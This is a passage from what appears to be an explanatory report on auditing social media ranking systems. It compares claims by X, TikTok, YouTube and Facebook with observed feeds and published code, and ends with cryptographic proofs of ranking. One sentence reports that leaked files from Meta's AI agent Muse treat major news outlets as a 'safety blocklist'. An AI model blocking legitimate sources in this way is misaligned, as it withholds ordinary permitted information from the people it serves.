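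The paper found that users were less likely to like or repost content they disagreed with, and likes and reposts made up more than nine-tenths of the interactions. Some retellings were less careful, including one from Stanford, where most of the work took place. Stanford HAI's summary, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

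### An insider agrees, and adds a claim

The paper appeared on 17 August 2026. The next day Nikita Bier, until recently X's head of product, responded in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026): "This is no longer true." He said that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait", meaning posts designed to make them angry, and that X had known angry replies were bringing people more of it. He also said that in July X had given the reply predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", and that this had reduced ragebait about tenfold.

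The first part of Bier's account strongly supports Epstein and colleagues. He had been in a position to know, and he was admitting something unflattering about a product he had run. He also describes the loop from replies to ragebait, which they could only infer. He did not say whether it affected Democrats more, so the study is still the only evidence for that finding.

He may well also be right that the study is out of date. PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* (2026) reports that X published a new ranking system based on its Grok language model in January 2026. Epstein and colleagues had finished collecting feeds more than a year before that, and Gauthier and colleagues more than two years before. Peer review takes so long that a platform can nearly always respond to a study of its ranking by saying that the system has changed.

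The tenfold reduction is a new insider claim, and Bier's admission about replies doesn't make it true. He gave no data, didn't define ragebait, and had an obvious interest in saying that the fix had worked. He was more modest on 13 July when he announced what seems to be the same change. In the announcement, quoted in Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026), he called it a "small tweak" to make people's posts more visible to their "mutuals", meaning people who follow each other. Even the 15 is doubtful. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the code X published in August, finds that the bonus adds 15 to a reply weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large, not fifteen.

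Users' impressions differ. *Twitter Thoughts For You* (2026), an essay by a heavy user of the site, describes praise for the new feed as seemingly universal, but Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) reports that its writer's feed "suggests otherwise". The essay also reports that accounts its author follows supplied 27% of his "For You" feed in April and 37% of the first 300 items after the July change.

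One person's feed is weak evidence, but the figures show how large a tenfold reduction would be. The share of his feed from accounts he doesn't follow fell from 73% to 63%, a drop of about 14%. If ragebait comes from strangers and fell in proportion to their other posts, it would also have fallen by about 14%, but Bier's claim requires 90%. For ragebait to fall that much, friends' posts would have had to replace almost nothing but ragebait. Alternatively, the loop may have reversed, so that people who saw less ragebait replied to it less and the system then showed them even less. In that case, ragebait should have kept falling for weeks after 13 July.

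### How to test the tenfold reduction

The best test would use a panel of volunteers whose extensions were already saving their feeds before 13 July. Researchers would take the first 100 "For You" posts from each person's feed for several weeks on either side of that date. Coders who didn't know the dates would mark the posts that seemed written to make readers angry. If Bier's claim is true, a share of 10% before that date should fall to about 1% after it.

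A quiet month for news could also reduce ragebait, so the test needs a control group. Users who have no mutual follows are a natural choice, because the boost can't apply to anything in their feeds. If ragebait fell as much for them as for people with hundreds of mutuals, something other than the boost's direct effect was responsible. The panel should also save chronological feeds, to show whether the people participants follow were posting less ragebait. According to *Twitter Thoughts For You*, users now have to select "Sort by Recent" by hand to get a chronological "Following" feed, so an extension that copies the tab without doing so may save a second ranked feed instead.

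Without records from before July, nobody can measure the original drop, but researchers could still test whether the boost reduces ragebait now. They could randomly split 400 volunteers into two groups of 200 and have each volunteer follow 30 others in the same group. All of these follows would be mutual in the first group, and none would be in the second. After a month, the researchers would compare the share of ragebait in the two groups' feeds.

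The formula used for test accounts, with a ρ of 0.1, gives 100 posts from each of 200 people an effective sample size of about 1,835 independent posts. That is enough to distinguish a share of 10% from one of 7%, a gap of more than three standard errors, and a difference between 10% and 1% would be obvious.

A small effect would be harder to interpret. The bonus multiplies the predicted chance of a reply, and volunteers who have never met may rarely reply to one another, so X might hardly promote their posts at all. The researchers would first have to check that posts from the new mutuals appeared more often in the first group's feeds. If they did and the amount of ragebait stayed the same, the result would count against Bier's explanation.

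## Official explanations and settings compared with observed behaviour

Bier made his claim about ragebait in a social media post. Companies also describe their ranking systems officially, in help pages, button labels, notices about why a post appeared, and announcements of improvements. Outsiders can test these statements with a declared-versus-observed comparison, which checks whether a platform behaves as the company says.

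To test an official explanation, the auditor first saves its exact wording and date. She then works out what users should see if it is true, measures what they do see, and reports the difference with its margin of error. Suppose a help page says that pressing a button will bring fewer videos like the one on screen. If the auditor presses it on one of two identical accounts, that account should then receive fewer such videos than the other. The claim could still be true if a few appeared, because the help page says only that there will be fewer.

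A mismatch between an official explanation and observed behaviour is stronger evidence than a match. If a notice tells a man that he is seeing a video because he commented on similar ones, and he has never commented on any, the notice is wrong. If he has commented, the notice may be right, but the system could have picked the video for another reason. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), note that proving an explanation faulty "only requires one example", while proving that explanations are always sound is probably impossible. When the explanation describes an average or a tendency, a gap between it and the observations counts as a mismatch only if it exceeds the noise floor.

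Even a clear mismatch shows only that the official statement is wrong. A whistleblower who contradicts it may be wrong too.

### Does "Not Interested" work?

TikTok lets users mark a video "Not Interested". Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them* quotes an announcement in which the company said its ranking includes "adjusting for things you indicate you're not interested in". Some users complain that the button does nothing.

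*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested TikTok by cloning accounts. TikTok's app constantly reports to the company which videos an account has watched. The researchers recorded these messages from a trained account, altered them to look as if they came from a new account, and resent them. The new account then had the same viewing history without having played any videos. Cloning avoids the chance differences that can develop when researchers train two matching accounts separately, because the clones start from the same point.

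To check the method, the team cloned one cooking account four times and requested the next 200 videos for each account without playing them. The clones' feeds contained about as much cooking as the original's, and far more than the feeds of three new accounts.

In a first experiment, six clones of a cooking account each went through 200 videos. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for the two clones that kept watching them and 16% for the two that skipped them. The last two watched each cooking video and then pressed "Not Interested". Their share was 4.75%, which was not significantly different from that of an untrained account. Compared with skipping, the button cut cooking videos by about 70%.

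The researchers' significance tests treated the 400 videos from each pair of accounts as independent. By the formula for test accounts, with a ρ of 0.1, those videos are worth only about 19 independent ones, too few to separate 16% from 4.75%. Repetition provides better evidence. The team ran the comparison five more times for each of three topics:

| Topic | Button beat skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after "Not Interested" |
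|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The button did better in ten runs, and the other five showed no clear difference. By chance alone, those ten results would all point the same way only about once in 500 times, so the claim that the button does nothing is wrong.

The relapse columns are about whether the effect lasts. For another 200 videos, one account in each pair went back to watching the topic while the other continued as before. The researchers counted a relapse if the first account received significantly more videos on the topic. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?* (2026) reports that unwanted topics may return "within minutes after stopping". But the accounts that went back to the topic also watched the videos in full,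 which is a new sign of interest, and a system that adjusts to users' activity should respond to it. No account stopped pressing the button but kept skipping the videos, as someone who still disliked the topic probably would.

The relapse rate after "Not Interested" may also be lower because an account that receives hardly any cooking videos has few chances to start watching them again.

Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that a button that doesn't work as labelled violates the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that sets duties for online platforms. TikTok had not replied when the article appeared. The experiment doesn't establish a violation, because the button usually did reduce the unwanted videos and TikTok doesn't say in its statement how long the reduction should last.

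### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

An earlier test used real people. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reports on 22,722 volunteers who shared data with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. An extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's thumbnails. According to *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little*, pressing the button sent YouTube one of the site's own forms of feedback, except in the control group, where it sent nothing. People in every group had therefore rejected a video, and only the message to YouTube differed.

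Mozilla's researchers, helped by a machine-learning model, judged whether later recommendations were too similar to the rejected videos. ArnoldIT's *Gee, A Button Does Not Work?* (2022) reports that "don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, "remove from history" 29%, and "dislike" and "not interested" 12% each. So if the control group received 100 unwanted recommendations, a similar group using "not interested" would have received about 88. DataEthics.eu reports that 39.3% of respondents to Mozilla's survey felt that the controls made no difference.

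A YouTube spokesperson, Elena Hernandez, objected that the buttons are not meant to block all content about a topic. This is a fair criticism of the 43% figure for "Don't recommend channel", because Mozilla's measure would count a similar video from a different channel as a failure, even though the button refers only to the rejected channel. A direct test would count how often that channel came back. The objection is less convincing for "not interested", since a user who presses it presumably hopes to remove more than one video.

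The TikTok accounts pressed the button on every video they identified as being about the topic, while Mozilla's volunteers pressed theirs when they chose to. The gap between the 70% on TikTok and Mozilla's 12% therefore doesn't show that TikTok's button is six times as effective.

### "Why am I seeing this?"

Explanations are hard to check because outsiders rarely know the true reason for a recommendation. Andreou and colleagues solved this problem by becoming advertisers on Facebook, where advertisers choose criteria for who should see an ad and users can click "Why am I seeing this?" to get a reason. The researchers had 35 people install an extension that saved these explanations, then aimed 135 campaigns at them, advertising holidays in Saarbrücken and Nice. At least one participant saw an ad from 96 of the campaigns, and the researchers could compare each explanation with the criteria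 they had chosen.

Seventy-nine campaigns used two or three targeting criteria, all of which applied to the people who saw the ad. Every notice named only one. When two criteria were of the same type, the notice named the more common one in all 52 cases. For example, the notice for an ad aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) would name video games. An advertiser could probably exploit this to hide a sensitive criterion behind a very common one.

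Facebook had not promised complete explanations. As Asia Times points out, its notices used phrases such as "one reason you're seeing this ad is". Omitting the other criteria made the notices less useful, but not false.

The researchers found a more serious problem with location. They set no location in 65 campaigns, yet every notice said the advertiser might want to reach people living where the user was. Facebook told Quartz that it was working to fix this, and that the notices use "may" because people can see an ad for reasons other than the advertiser's choices. That is true of ads in general, but this part of the notice described what the advertiser wanted, and the researchers had not asked for any location.

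TikTok later added explanations to ordinary videos. *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) compared these explanations with the behaviour of test accounts. One account had never posted a comment, but 34% of its recommended videos came with the explanation "You commented on similar videos".

Those explanations were false, but an account that did comment might never have revealed the error, because the same explanations would have looked right. The error doesn't show why TikTok chose the videos, or whether it was hiding the reason or carelessly attaching stock phrases. Other explanations, such as "This video is popular in your country", were so general that they could be true without being the reason for the choice. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) proved in *The Bouncer Problem* that a user cannot verify one explanation from a remote system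 on its own, even if it fits everything she can check.

### YouTube's 70%

Company-wide claims often depend on data that only the company has. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those claiming the earth is flat. It said the change would apply to less than 1% of the site's content. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, published that December, reported a resulting 70% average drop in the time Americans spent watching such content through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to.

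For *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (2020), Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid recorded recommendations every day from October 2018 to February 2020. Chaslot is the former YouTube engineer who later gave evidence to British parliamentarians. Each day, the team took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels and collected the first 20 "watch next" recommendations beside it. They kept the day's 1,000 most recommended videos, and a classifier used each video's text and comments to estimate how likely it was to promote a conspiracy theory. In total they analysed more than 8 million recommendations.

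The share of conspiracy videos peaked at almost 10% in late 2018 and briefly fell to 3% around the start of June 2019. The researchers also calculated a share that gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, which more people see. This weighted share rose again after May 2019, and by the end of the study it was only 40% below its level when YouTube announced the changes.

| | YouTube | Faddoul and colleagues |
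|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Time spent watching | Share of recommendations |
| Content | "Borderline" videos and harmful misinformation, found by human raters and models | Conspiracy videos, found by a classifier |
| Viewer | US users | Logged-out visitor with a US network address |
| Latest measurement | 17 September to 14 October 2019 | February 2020 |
| Fall since January 2019 | 70% | 40%, weighted by popularity |

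The two percentages can both be right. Watch time depends on how many recommendations people get, how often they click and how long they watch after each click. Suppose YouTube makes 1,000 recommendations of borderline videos, each with a 5% chance of a click, and each click leads to 10 minutes of viewing, for a total of 500 minutes. If YouTube cuts the recommendations to 600 and moves them down the list, so that the chance of a click halves, the total falls to 150 minutes. Recommendations have fallen by 40% and watch time by 70%.

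The study also did not cover personalised recommendations. YouTube may have kept recommending conspiracy videos to people who often watched them, or it may have reduced those recommendations more for these viewers than for logged-out visitors.

The size of the fall also depends on the baseline. Conspiracy recommendations had boomed just before YouTube's announcement, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. But changes in which channels supplied them suggest that YouTube did intervene. Ten channels that had supplied more than 20% of the conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 later supplied less than 0.5%, and a general loss of interest would be unlikely to reduce their share so sharply. The share from five other channels, including Fox News and Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5% to 25%.

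Faddoul and colleagues called YouTube's announcements mostly consistent with their findings. Their data support the claim that YouTube reduced its recommendations of conspiracy videos, but only YouTube's own viewing records could confirm the 70% drop in watch time that the company reported.

### Advertising to minors

Auditors can also compare a platform's behaviour with the law. The DSA forbids platforms to show advertising based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Profiling means using personal data to infer things such as a person's interests. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) tested whether TikTok complies.

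They paired accounts registered as belonging to 16- or 17-year-olds with accounts for 20- or 21-year-olds. Both accounts in a pair had the same gender, a German network address and the same interest: beauty, fitness or gaming. (The team dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because its videos were too hard to classify.) Each account used TikTok for an hour a day over ten days in December 2025, watching, liking and bookmarking videos that matched its interest. A vision-language model then identified 1,346 advertisements among 7,095 videos. The researchers calculated

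profiling effect = share of an account's ads that match its interest − share of ads on that topic among accounts of the same age with other interests

The adult accounts received 515 formal ads, the kind that advertisers pay TikTok to show, and the minors' accounts received 28. This is good evidence that TikTok shows fewer formal ads to accounts with a minor's birth date, although in the beauty pair the minor received 21 and the adult received 6. The profiling effect for the adults' formal ads was between 10 and 16 percentage points.

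Solarova and colleagues also conclude that TikTok's formal ads comply with the ban on profiling, but 28 ads are too few to show that. The fitness minor received no formal ads. For the beauty minor, one of 21 ads matched, and the effect was negative. For the gaming minor, the effect was +33 points, because three of seven ads were about gaming, compared with two of the beauty minor's 21. That difference is significant at the 5% level in the researchers' test, but such tests are unreliable with so few ads. An exact calculation from the same counts gives a probability of about 8% that chance would produce a gap this large. The data can't show whether TikTok profiles minors for formal ads.

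The evidence of profiling is much stronger for other advertising. Minors saw 237 videos in which creators or brands promoted products without paying TikTok to distribute them, mostly without the required label. Of these, 217 matched the account's interest, and the profiling effects ranged from 84 to 93 points. The DSA's definition of advertising covers only promotion that the platform is paid to distribute, so using profiling to show minors these videos does not violate the ban.

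These large effects don't show that TikTok targets minors with commercial videos in particular. A system that shows beauty videos to people who like them will also show those people videos that promote lipstick. To distinguish such targeting from ordinary personalisation, the researchers could have calculated the same effect for videos that weren't advertising. If it was also around 85 points, ordinary personalisation would be enough to explain the result. The minors would still have seen advertising matched to their interests, which is the researchers' main concern.

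### Innocent reasons for a gap

A platform's observed behaviour can differ from its official explanations or settings even when nobody has lied. One possible cause is delay, as happened when some of Facebook's recommendations of political groups came from stored lists. Repeating the measurement helps to identify delay, because a gap caused by it should shrink over time.

Companies also introduce changes in stages. YouTube's reduction of borderline recommendations began in the United States and only reached every market by March 2021, according to a later YouTube document. An auditor in Brazil in the summer of 2019 could have found no change even though YouTube's statement about the US was true. TikTok said it would introduce its video explanations "over the coming weeks". Auditors should therefore record each account's country, app version and date, and check whether the mismatch between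 the official explanation and observed behaviour appears only in some groups of accounts.

The system may also have changed between the statement and the test, or since the test. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that audits of TikTok were hard to reproduce and that their findings did not stay valid for long.

Ambiguous wording is harder to resolve because more data won't help. The same later document shortens YouTube's claim to a "70% drop in watchtime on non-subscribed, recommended content". Taken literally, that covers every recommended video from channels the viewer doesn't subscribe to, not just the borderline ones. "Not interested" could refer to a video, a creator or a whole topic, for a day or permanently. Before collecting data, auditors can write down each reasonable reading, so that they can report a result for each, and ask the company which recommendations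 a button is supposed to stop. An answer from YouTube would have made it much harder for either side to dispute afterwards what Mozilla should have measured.

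## Reading published source code

Source code is less open to disputes over wording than a help page, because a computer can't run an ambiguous instruction. It should therefore be the best evidence for checking an insider claim, but outsiders rarely get to read it. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which examined source code directly, and that one studied news apps. X is the only major social network that has published parts of its ranking code. It has done so several times since 2023, and the releases are easy to confuse.

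### Five releases in two repositories

Twitter first published its ranking code on 31 March 2023. Li and Gao explain in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) that the system gathered about 1,500 candidate tweets, estimated how the user would react to each and added up the weighted estimates. The engagement weights that people still quote come from this release: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the author responds to. Twitter put them in a separate repository of machine-learning code, which may be why the essay *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* (2026) says the 2023 weights were not public.

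Published figures conflict even for this one release. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that a reply was worth 27 retweets, but by the weights Li and Gao list, it was worth 13.5 retweets, or 27 likes. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that Twitter changed the file once soon after the release, so both figures may have been right at different times. Or someone may have confused likes with retweets.

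Elon Musk said in March 2023 that Twitter would update its algorithm "every 24 to 48 hours". Bekavac and Mayer count only two substantive updates to the public repository since then, in July 2023 and September 2025. The second rebuilt the code for the "For You" feed and added labels that Grok, X's large language model, attaches to posts.

On 20 January 2026, X published a rewritten system in a new repository. A model adapted from Grok predicted 15 reactions to each post, according to PPC Land (2026). X withheld the weights "for security reasons". It also left out the advertising code, which Musk had promised to include. An update on 15 May raised the number of predicted reactions to 19 and added a small working copy of the model, but X still withheld the weights.

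X finally published the weights on 13 August 2026, together with its filters and model settings. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which quotes TechCrunch, reports that this made the code roughly 10 to 15 times larger. Li and Gao note that the reply weight was now 5.0. A like still had a weight of 0.5, according to JOPR, so a reply now counted as much as 10 likes, down from 27.

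| Release | New material | Engagement weights | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | First code for the ranked feed | In a separate repository; reply 13.5 | Epstein and colleagues; Li and Gao |
| September 2025 | Same repository, with a rebuilt feed and Grok labels | All 30 set to 0 | Bekavac and Mayer |
| January 2026 | New repository, rewritten around a Grok-based model | Withheld | Researchers quoted by Engadget |
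| May 2026 | Small working copy of the model | Withheld | *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* |
| August 2026 | Filters and settings | Published; reply 5.0 | JOPR; Li and Gao, in one extra test |

The weights have changed again since August. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who reads every release with the help of the AI model Claude, counts 211 changed files in one early December release. By his figures, the penalty for "not interested" has fallen from about 86 likes in August to 79. Its weight moved from −43.2 to −55.72, but the weight on a like rose proportionally more, to 0.708. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported in August that copying a post's link was worth 40 likes. By December it was worth 28.

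Any number quoted from X's code therefore needs a date. PiunikaWeb (2026) attached the 2023 weights to the January 2026 code, which contained no weights. Researchers risk a similar mistake. Epstein and colleagues applied the 2023 ratio of 27 to 1 to feeds from the autumn of 2024, and Li and Gao used the March 2023 system to study tweets from the 2024 election campaign. Both teams assumed that X was still using those weights. Nobody outside the company can check this, because X published no substantive update between July 2023 and September 2025.

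### Working back from the timeline

Bekavac and Mayer audited the September 2025 version, which runs to about 615,000 lines. Reading it all would have been impractical, so they used X's public statements, but only to decide what to inspect. They first listed the components that X described as live or recently changed, such as the Grok labels and account verification.

They entered the code at the point where it assembles the visible timeline and worked back from there to each component on the list. If the "For You" feed never reached a component, they set it aside. They traced the others further, to whatever produced the information each one used. Some trails ended inside the published code. Others ended at a dead-end, a point where the code depends on a model, value or service that X did not publish. Finally, they sorted the components into four tiers:

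| Tier | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The rule and its numbers | The 48-hour limit on a post's age |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the numbers X runs it with | The reduction for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| III. Interface only | That the code asks another system for an answer, and what kind of answer it gets | Grok's labels |
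| IV. Opaque | A name | The table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra chances to be found |

They followed one post through the system to show how the tiers combine. The post is a reply by a user with a paid blue checkmark, and X is deciding whether to show it to someone who doesn't follow him.

First the system has to find the reply. About 35 sources supply posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. Settings outside the code determine which sources run (tier II), and several of the sources search indexes that X has not published (tier III). The reply must then be less than 48 hours old and new to the viewer, and the code for these rules is complete (tier I). Next, outside services (tier III) supply the author's checkmark status and a measure of how well the reply fits the viewer's interests, along with Grok's labels if X has switched them on.

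An unpublished model called Navi then estimates the probabilities of 15 reactions (tier III), and the code multiplies them by weights that it doesn't contain (tier II). It multiplies the total by 75% because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by 75% again because the post is a reply, which leaves about 56%. Both 75% figures are defaults that X can override (tier II). Four filters can remove the reply if Grok has labelled it as gore, adult content, spam or violence. If they don't remove it, the system merges it with advertisements and about twenty other kinds of module, which have fixed positions in the code (tier I).

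Someone who reads all this can be certain that the published system rejects a three-day-old reply, but can't tell where it would rank a fresh one.

### Dead-ends and dead code

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends in code that the feed still uses. Three belong to tier II, six to tier III and four to tier IV. The dead ends include both ranking models, the definitions of Grok's labels, the source of the "evergreen" table and the switches that turn whole components on or off.

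Another is the set of 30 ranking weights, all of which are 0 in the release. X can't be ranking with those values, because every post would get a score of 0. The permitted ranges show that the weight on reports can't be positive and the five weights on time spent can't be negative. But 22 of the 30 weights can lie anywhere between −10,000 and 10,000, so for most reactions the code doesn't even show whether they help or hurt a post.

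The names of Grok's labels, such as "spam", "slop" and "low quality", are weak evidence of what the labels cover. In an example from Bekavac and Mayer, leaked files from Meta's AI agent Muse contain a list of blocked sites that Muse treats as a "safety blocklist", and the list includes the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press.

Checking whether the feed reaches a piece of code also prevented old code from being mistaken for current code. The 2025 update left three of the 2023 pipelines in the repository, although nothing in the new feed calls them. These files refer to 36 settings that the release doesn't define. The July 2023 version defines all 36, so they are remnants of the old system rather than more dead ends. Some belong to filters against "competitor" accounts and web addresses. Someone who only searched the 2025 code for "competitor" could have announced that X was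 hiding its rivals' posts, based on code that the published feed no longer runs.

### Does paying buy reach?

Readers can test the claim that X favours paying users directly against the published code. In the March 2023 release, a blue checkmark multiplied a post's score by 4 for the author's followers and by 2 for everyone else. The code also exempted verified authors from the usual requirement that, for a post to reach a stranger, someone in the stranger's network must have liked it or followed its author. The July 2023 version added boosts of 1.1 and 1.3 for creators eligible to sell subscriptions.

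By September 2025 these boosts had either disappeared or remained only in code that the feed doesn't run. The releases show that the published system once contained an explicit boost for paying accounts and that X later removed it.

The published code doesn't establish that paying no longer affects ranking. The checkmark is still an input to Navi, which may have learned to raise or lower scores because of it. The repository also still contains an older recommendation service that puts verified authors first by default, and the push notification code still calls it. The May 2026 release contains no explicit boost either, but *X just open-sourced its algorithm again* notes that the new model might have learned to recognise paying authors.

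With the production model, a researcher could score the same posts with and without the checkmark and compare the results, as Bekavac and Mayer propose. If she didn't have the model, she could recruit 200 similar accounts, buy checkmarks for a random half of them and compare how often each group's posts reach people who don't follow the author. That would measure the effect of paying, but it wouldn't show whether the effect came from the model or from a setting that X keeps outside the code.

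### Present in the code, but switched on?

Some components don't affect the order of posts. In the 2025 code, Grok can label a post's political inclination as left, right or neutral. A programmer's comment beside the label reads "Does not affect the recommendations." Comments don't affect how code runs, so this one is an insider claim. Bekavac and Mayer tested it by looking for any filter, model input or score adjustment that used the label, and found none. They did find logging code, off by default, that counts how many left, right and neutral posts each viewer receives. The comment is therefore true of the published code, but a service that X hasn't published could still use the label.

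A component that would affect ranking may also be switched off. Mick found that X now labels posts that fish for replies and that, according to X's description, such posts get no credit for predicted replies. The public code doesn't show whether this rule is switched on. Mick thinks it probably is, because X looks up the labels of 200 posts each time it builds a feed and wouldn't do that if it didn't use them. But companies do test new components by running them without using the results, as the 2025 code does with a search for older videos.

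A switch's published value may not apply to all users, since X can vary its settings between experiment groups. Test accounts can help check whether it does. If the switch is on for everyone, posts with the label should get less reach than similar posts without it.

### X's case for openness and the researchers' reply

Musk said in 2023 that publishing the code would let anyone "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". After the January 2026 release he conceded that the algorithm was "dumb" but said people could at least watch X improve it, which no other social media company allowed. In August, Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said more specifically that outsiders could see how X gathers, ranks and filters posts, and could run some of the systems themselves.

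Critics had complained since 2023 that the published code was incomplete. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, found that the first release lacked key parameters, lists of model inputs and the models' learned values. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the January 2026 code was "redacted" too, and that it gave a false impression that outsiders could use it for oversight. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social networks, said he had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted the training data, because a model trained on biased data may be biased regardless of the surrounding code.

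Lazzaroni also said that the older system scored posts by their actual numbers of likes and replies, whereas the new one predicts reactions. That exaggerates the change, because the 2023 formula also used predicted probabilities.

X has since answered some of these objections. The May release included a model that anyone can run, but it is a frozen copy with only four layers, while the production model is larger and keeps learning. The August weights show which reactions X says it rewards, and by how much. That fills the most important gap in tier II for the new system, but the weights behind the 2025 feed that Bekavac and Mayer audited remain unknown.

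The new weights also make some insider claims easy to check. For example, they show a fourfold increase for friends' posts, not the "15x boost" Bier claimed. It would have been hard to tell the two apart with an outside test.

Suppose the model predicts that a post has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. With the 2023 weights, likes contribute 0.05 to the post's score and replies 0.135, so replies supply 73% of the total. With the August weights, likes and replies each contribute 0.05. The weights don't explain why the model predicted a 1% chance of a reply rather than 3%. If the model underestimates the appeal of posts in Kyrgyz, for example, those posts will rank too low even though no weight depends on language. To check this, outsiders would need the production model and its training data, which X has not published. They also lack Grok's instructions for labeling posts.

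### Rebuilding the system

Researchers can also use published code to test changes that X would never let them make. Li and Gao rebuilt the March 2023 ranking system and simulated how tweets from the 2024 election campaign would spread under different scoring rules. Changing the scoring weights did little to reduce the exposure of tweets linking to low-credibility sources, and sometimes increased it. A rule that held a tweet back unless the system predicted enough replies and quotes worked much better.

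They attribute this to the weighted sum, in which many expected likes can offset a lack of expected replies. In their data, replies accounted for 33.0% of the engagement with low-credibility tweets, compared with 46.4% for high-credibility tweets with the same total engagement.

Li and Gao had Twitter's formula but not its trained model, so they had to build and calibrate a substitute. Their result shows how such a formula can behave, not what X did with those tweets. They also treat replies as a sign of thoughtful engagement because replying takes effort, but Bier's account suggests a problem, since people put effort into angry replies too. A rule that requires replies might reduce misinformation but also increase ragebait.

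### Proving that the published code is running

All of this evidence is about the code X has published, and X could be running something else. The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Musk promised to open the entire codebase and to invite outside reviewers to confirm that it matches what runs on X's servers. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, points out that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that by 25 July X had not named an auditor or explained how an audit would work.

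Outsiders can look for contradictions between the published code and what the platform recommends. For example, a four-day-old recommended post would conflict with the 48-hour limit, unless it came through the video carousel, whose code is missing from the 2025 release. Finding no contradictions wouldn't prove that the running system matches the published code, because the two might differ only in cases nobody tested.

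Inspectors with access to X's servers could build the program from the public code and compare its hash with that of the running program. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. Matching hashes would show only that the inspected servers were running the public code on the day of the inspection.

A cryptographic proof could let outsiders check individual feeds without an on-site inspection. X would first publish a hash of its model and settings, which would commit it to them without revealing them. With each feed, X would also produce a proof that the published code, run with the hashed model and settings on the given posts and the user's history, gives the order shown.

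To produce the proof, software rewrites the whole calculation as a huge set of equations, and X's server shows that it holds numbers that satisfy them all. The user's app checks the equations at random points, where a false solution would almost certainly fail. A zero-knowledge proof confirms that the statement is true without revealing anything about the model's numbers, so X could prove that it had used the model while keeping it secret.

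To make this work, the company would have to publish a new hash in a public log for every update and experimental version, so that it couldn't quietly give different users different hashes. The proof would also have to cover Grok's labels and the filters, or the company could still hide changes there.

The inputs are harder to verify. A proof that X ranked 1,000 posts correctly doesn't show whether X removed other posts before ranking began. X would also have to commit to its list of candidate posts and its records of user activity. Users could then check the parts they know about, such as their own likes.

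Producing a proof takes far more computing power than ranking the posts, so X could hardly produce one for every feed. It could instead publish a hash of each feed and its inputs as it served them, and let auditors choose afterwards which feeds it had to prove. If X had tampered with 1% of feeds, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If it had tampered with one feed in 10,000, auditors would need about 30,000 checks for the same chance.

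If Twitter had been committing to its ranking code and settings in February 2023, and proving that its feeds came from them, a thousandfold boost for Musk's tweets would have had to appear in the committed code or settings. Otherwise, Twitter could not have produced valid proofs for the feeds the boost changed.

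## What outside evidence can and cannot prove: the formal results

Without cryptographic proofs, outsiders have to infer how a system works from what it shows. Researchers have proved several limits on what outsiders can conclude this way, however good the data are.

### Two rankers with the same feed

Suppose an insider says that a social network penalises petitions. The table compares two invented systems that score posts by the predicted chance of a like. The rule-based ranker predicts that chance from a post's topic, then halves the score of any post with a petition. The learned ranker has no such rule, but its model has learned that users like petition posts half as often as other posts on the same topic.

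| Post | Rule-based ranker | Learned ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Recipe | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Dog photo with petition | 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Recipe with petition | 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04 | 0.04 |

The insider's claim is true of one system and false of the other, yet both produce the same scores and order. Collecting thousands more feeds from the same users wouldn't help tell them apart, because both systems would produce the same feeds. The argument over whether X penalises posts with links involves the same ambiguity.

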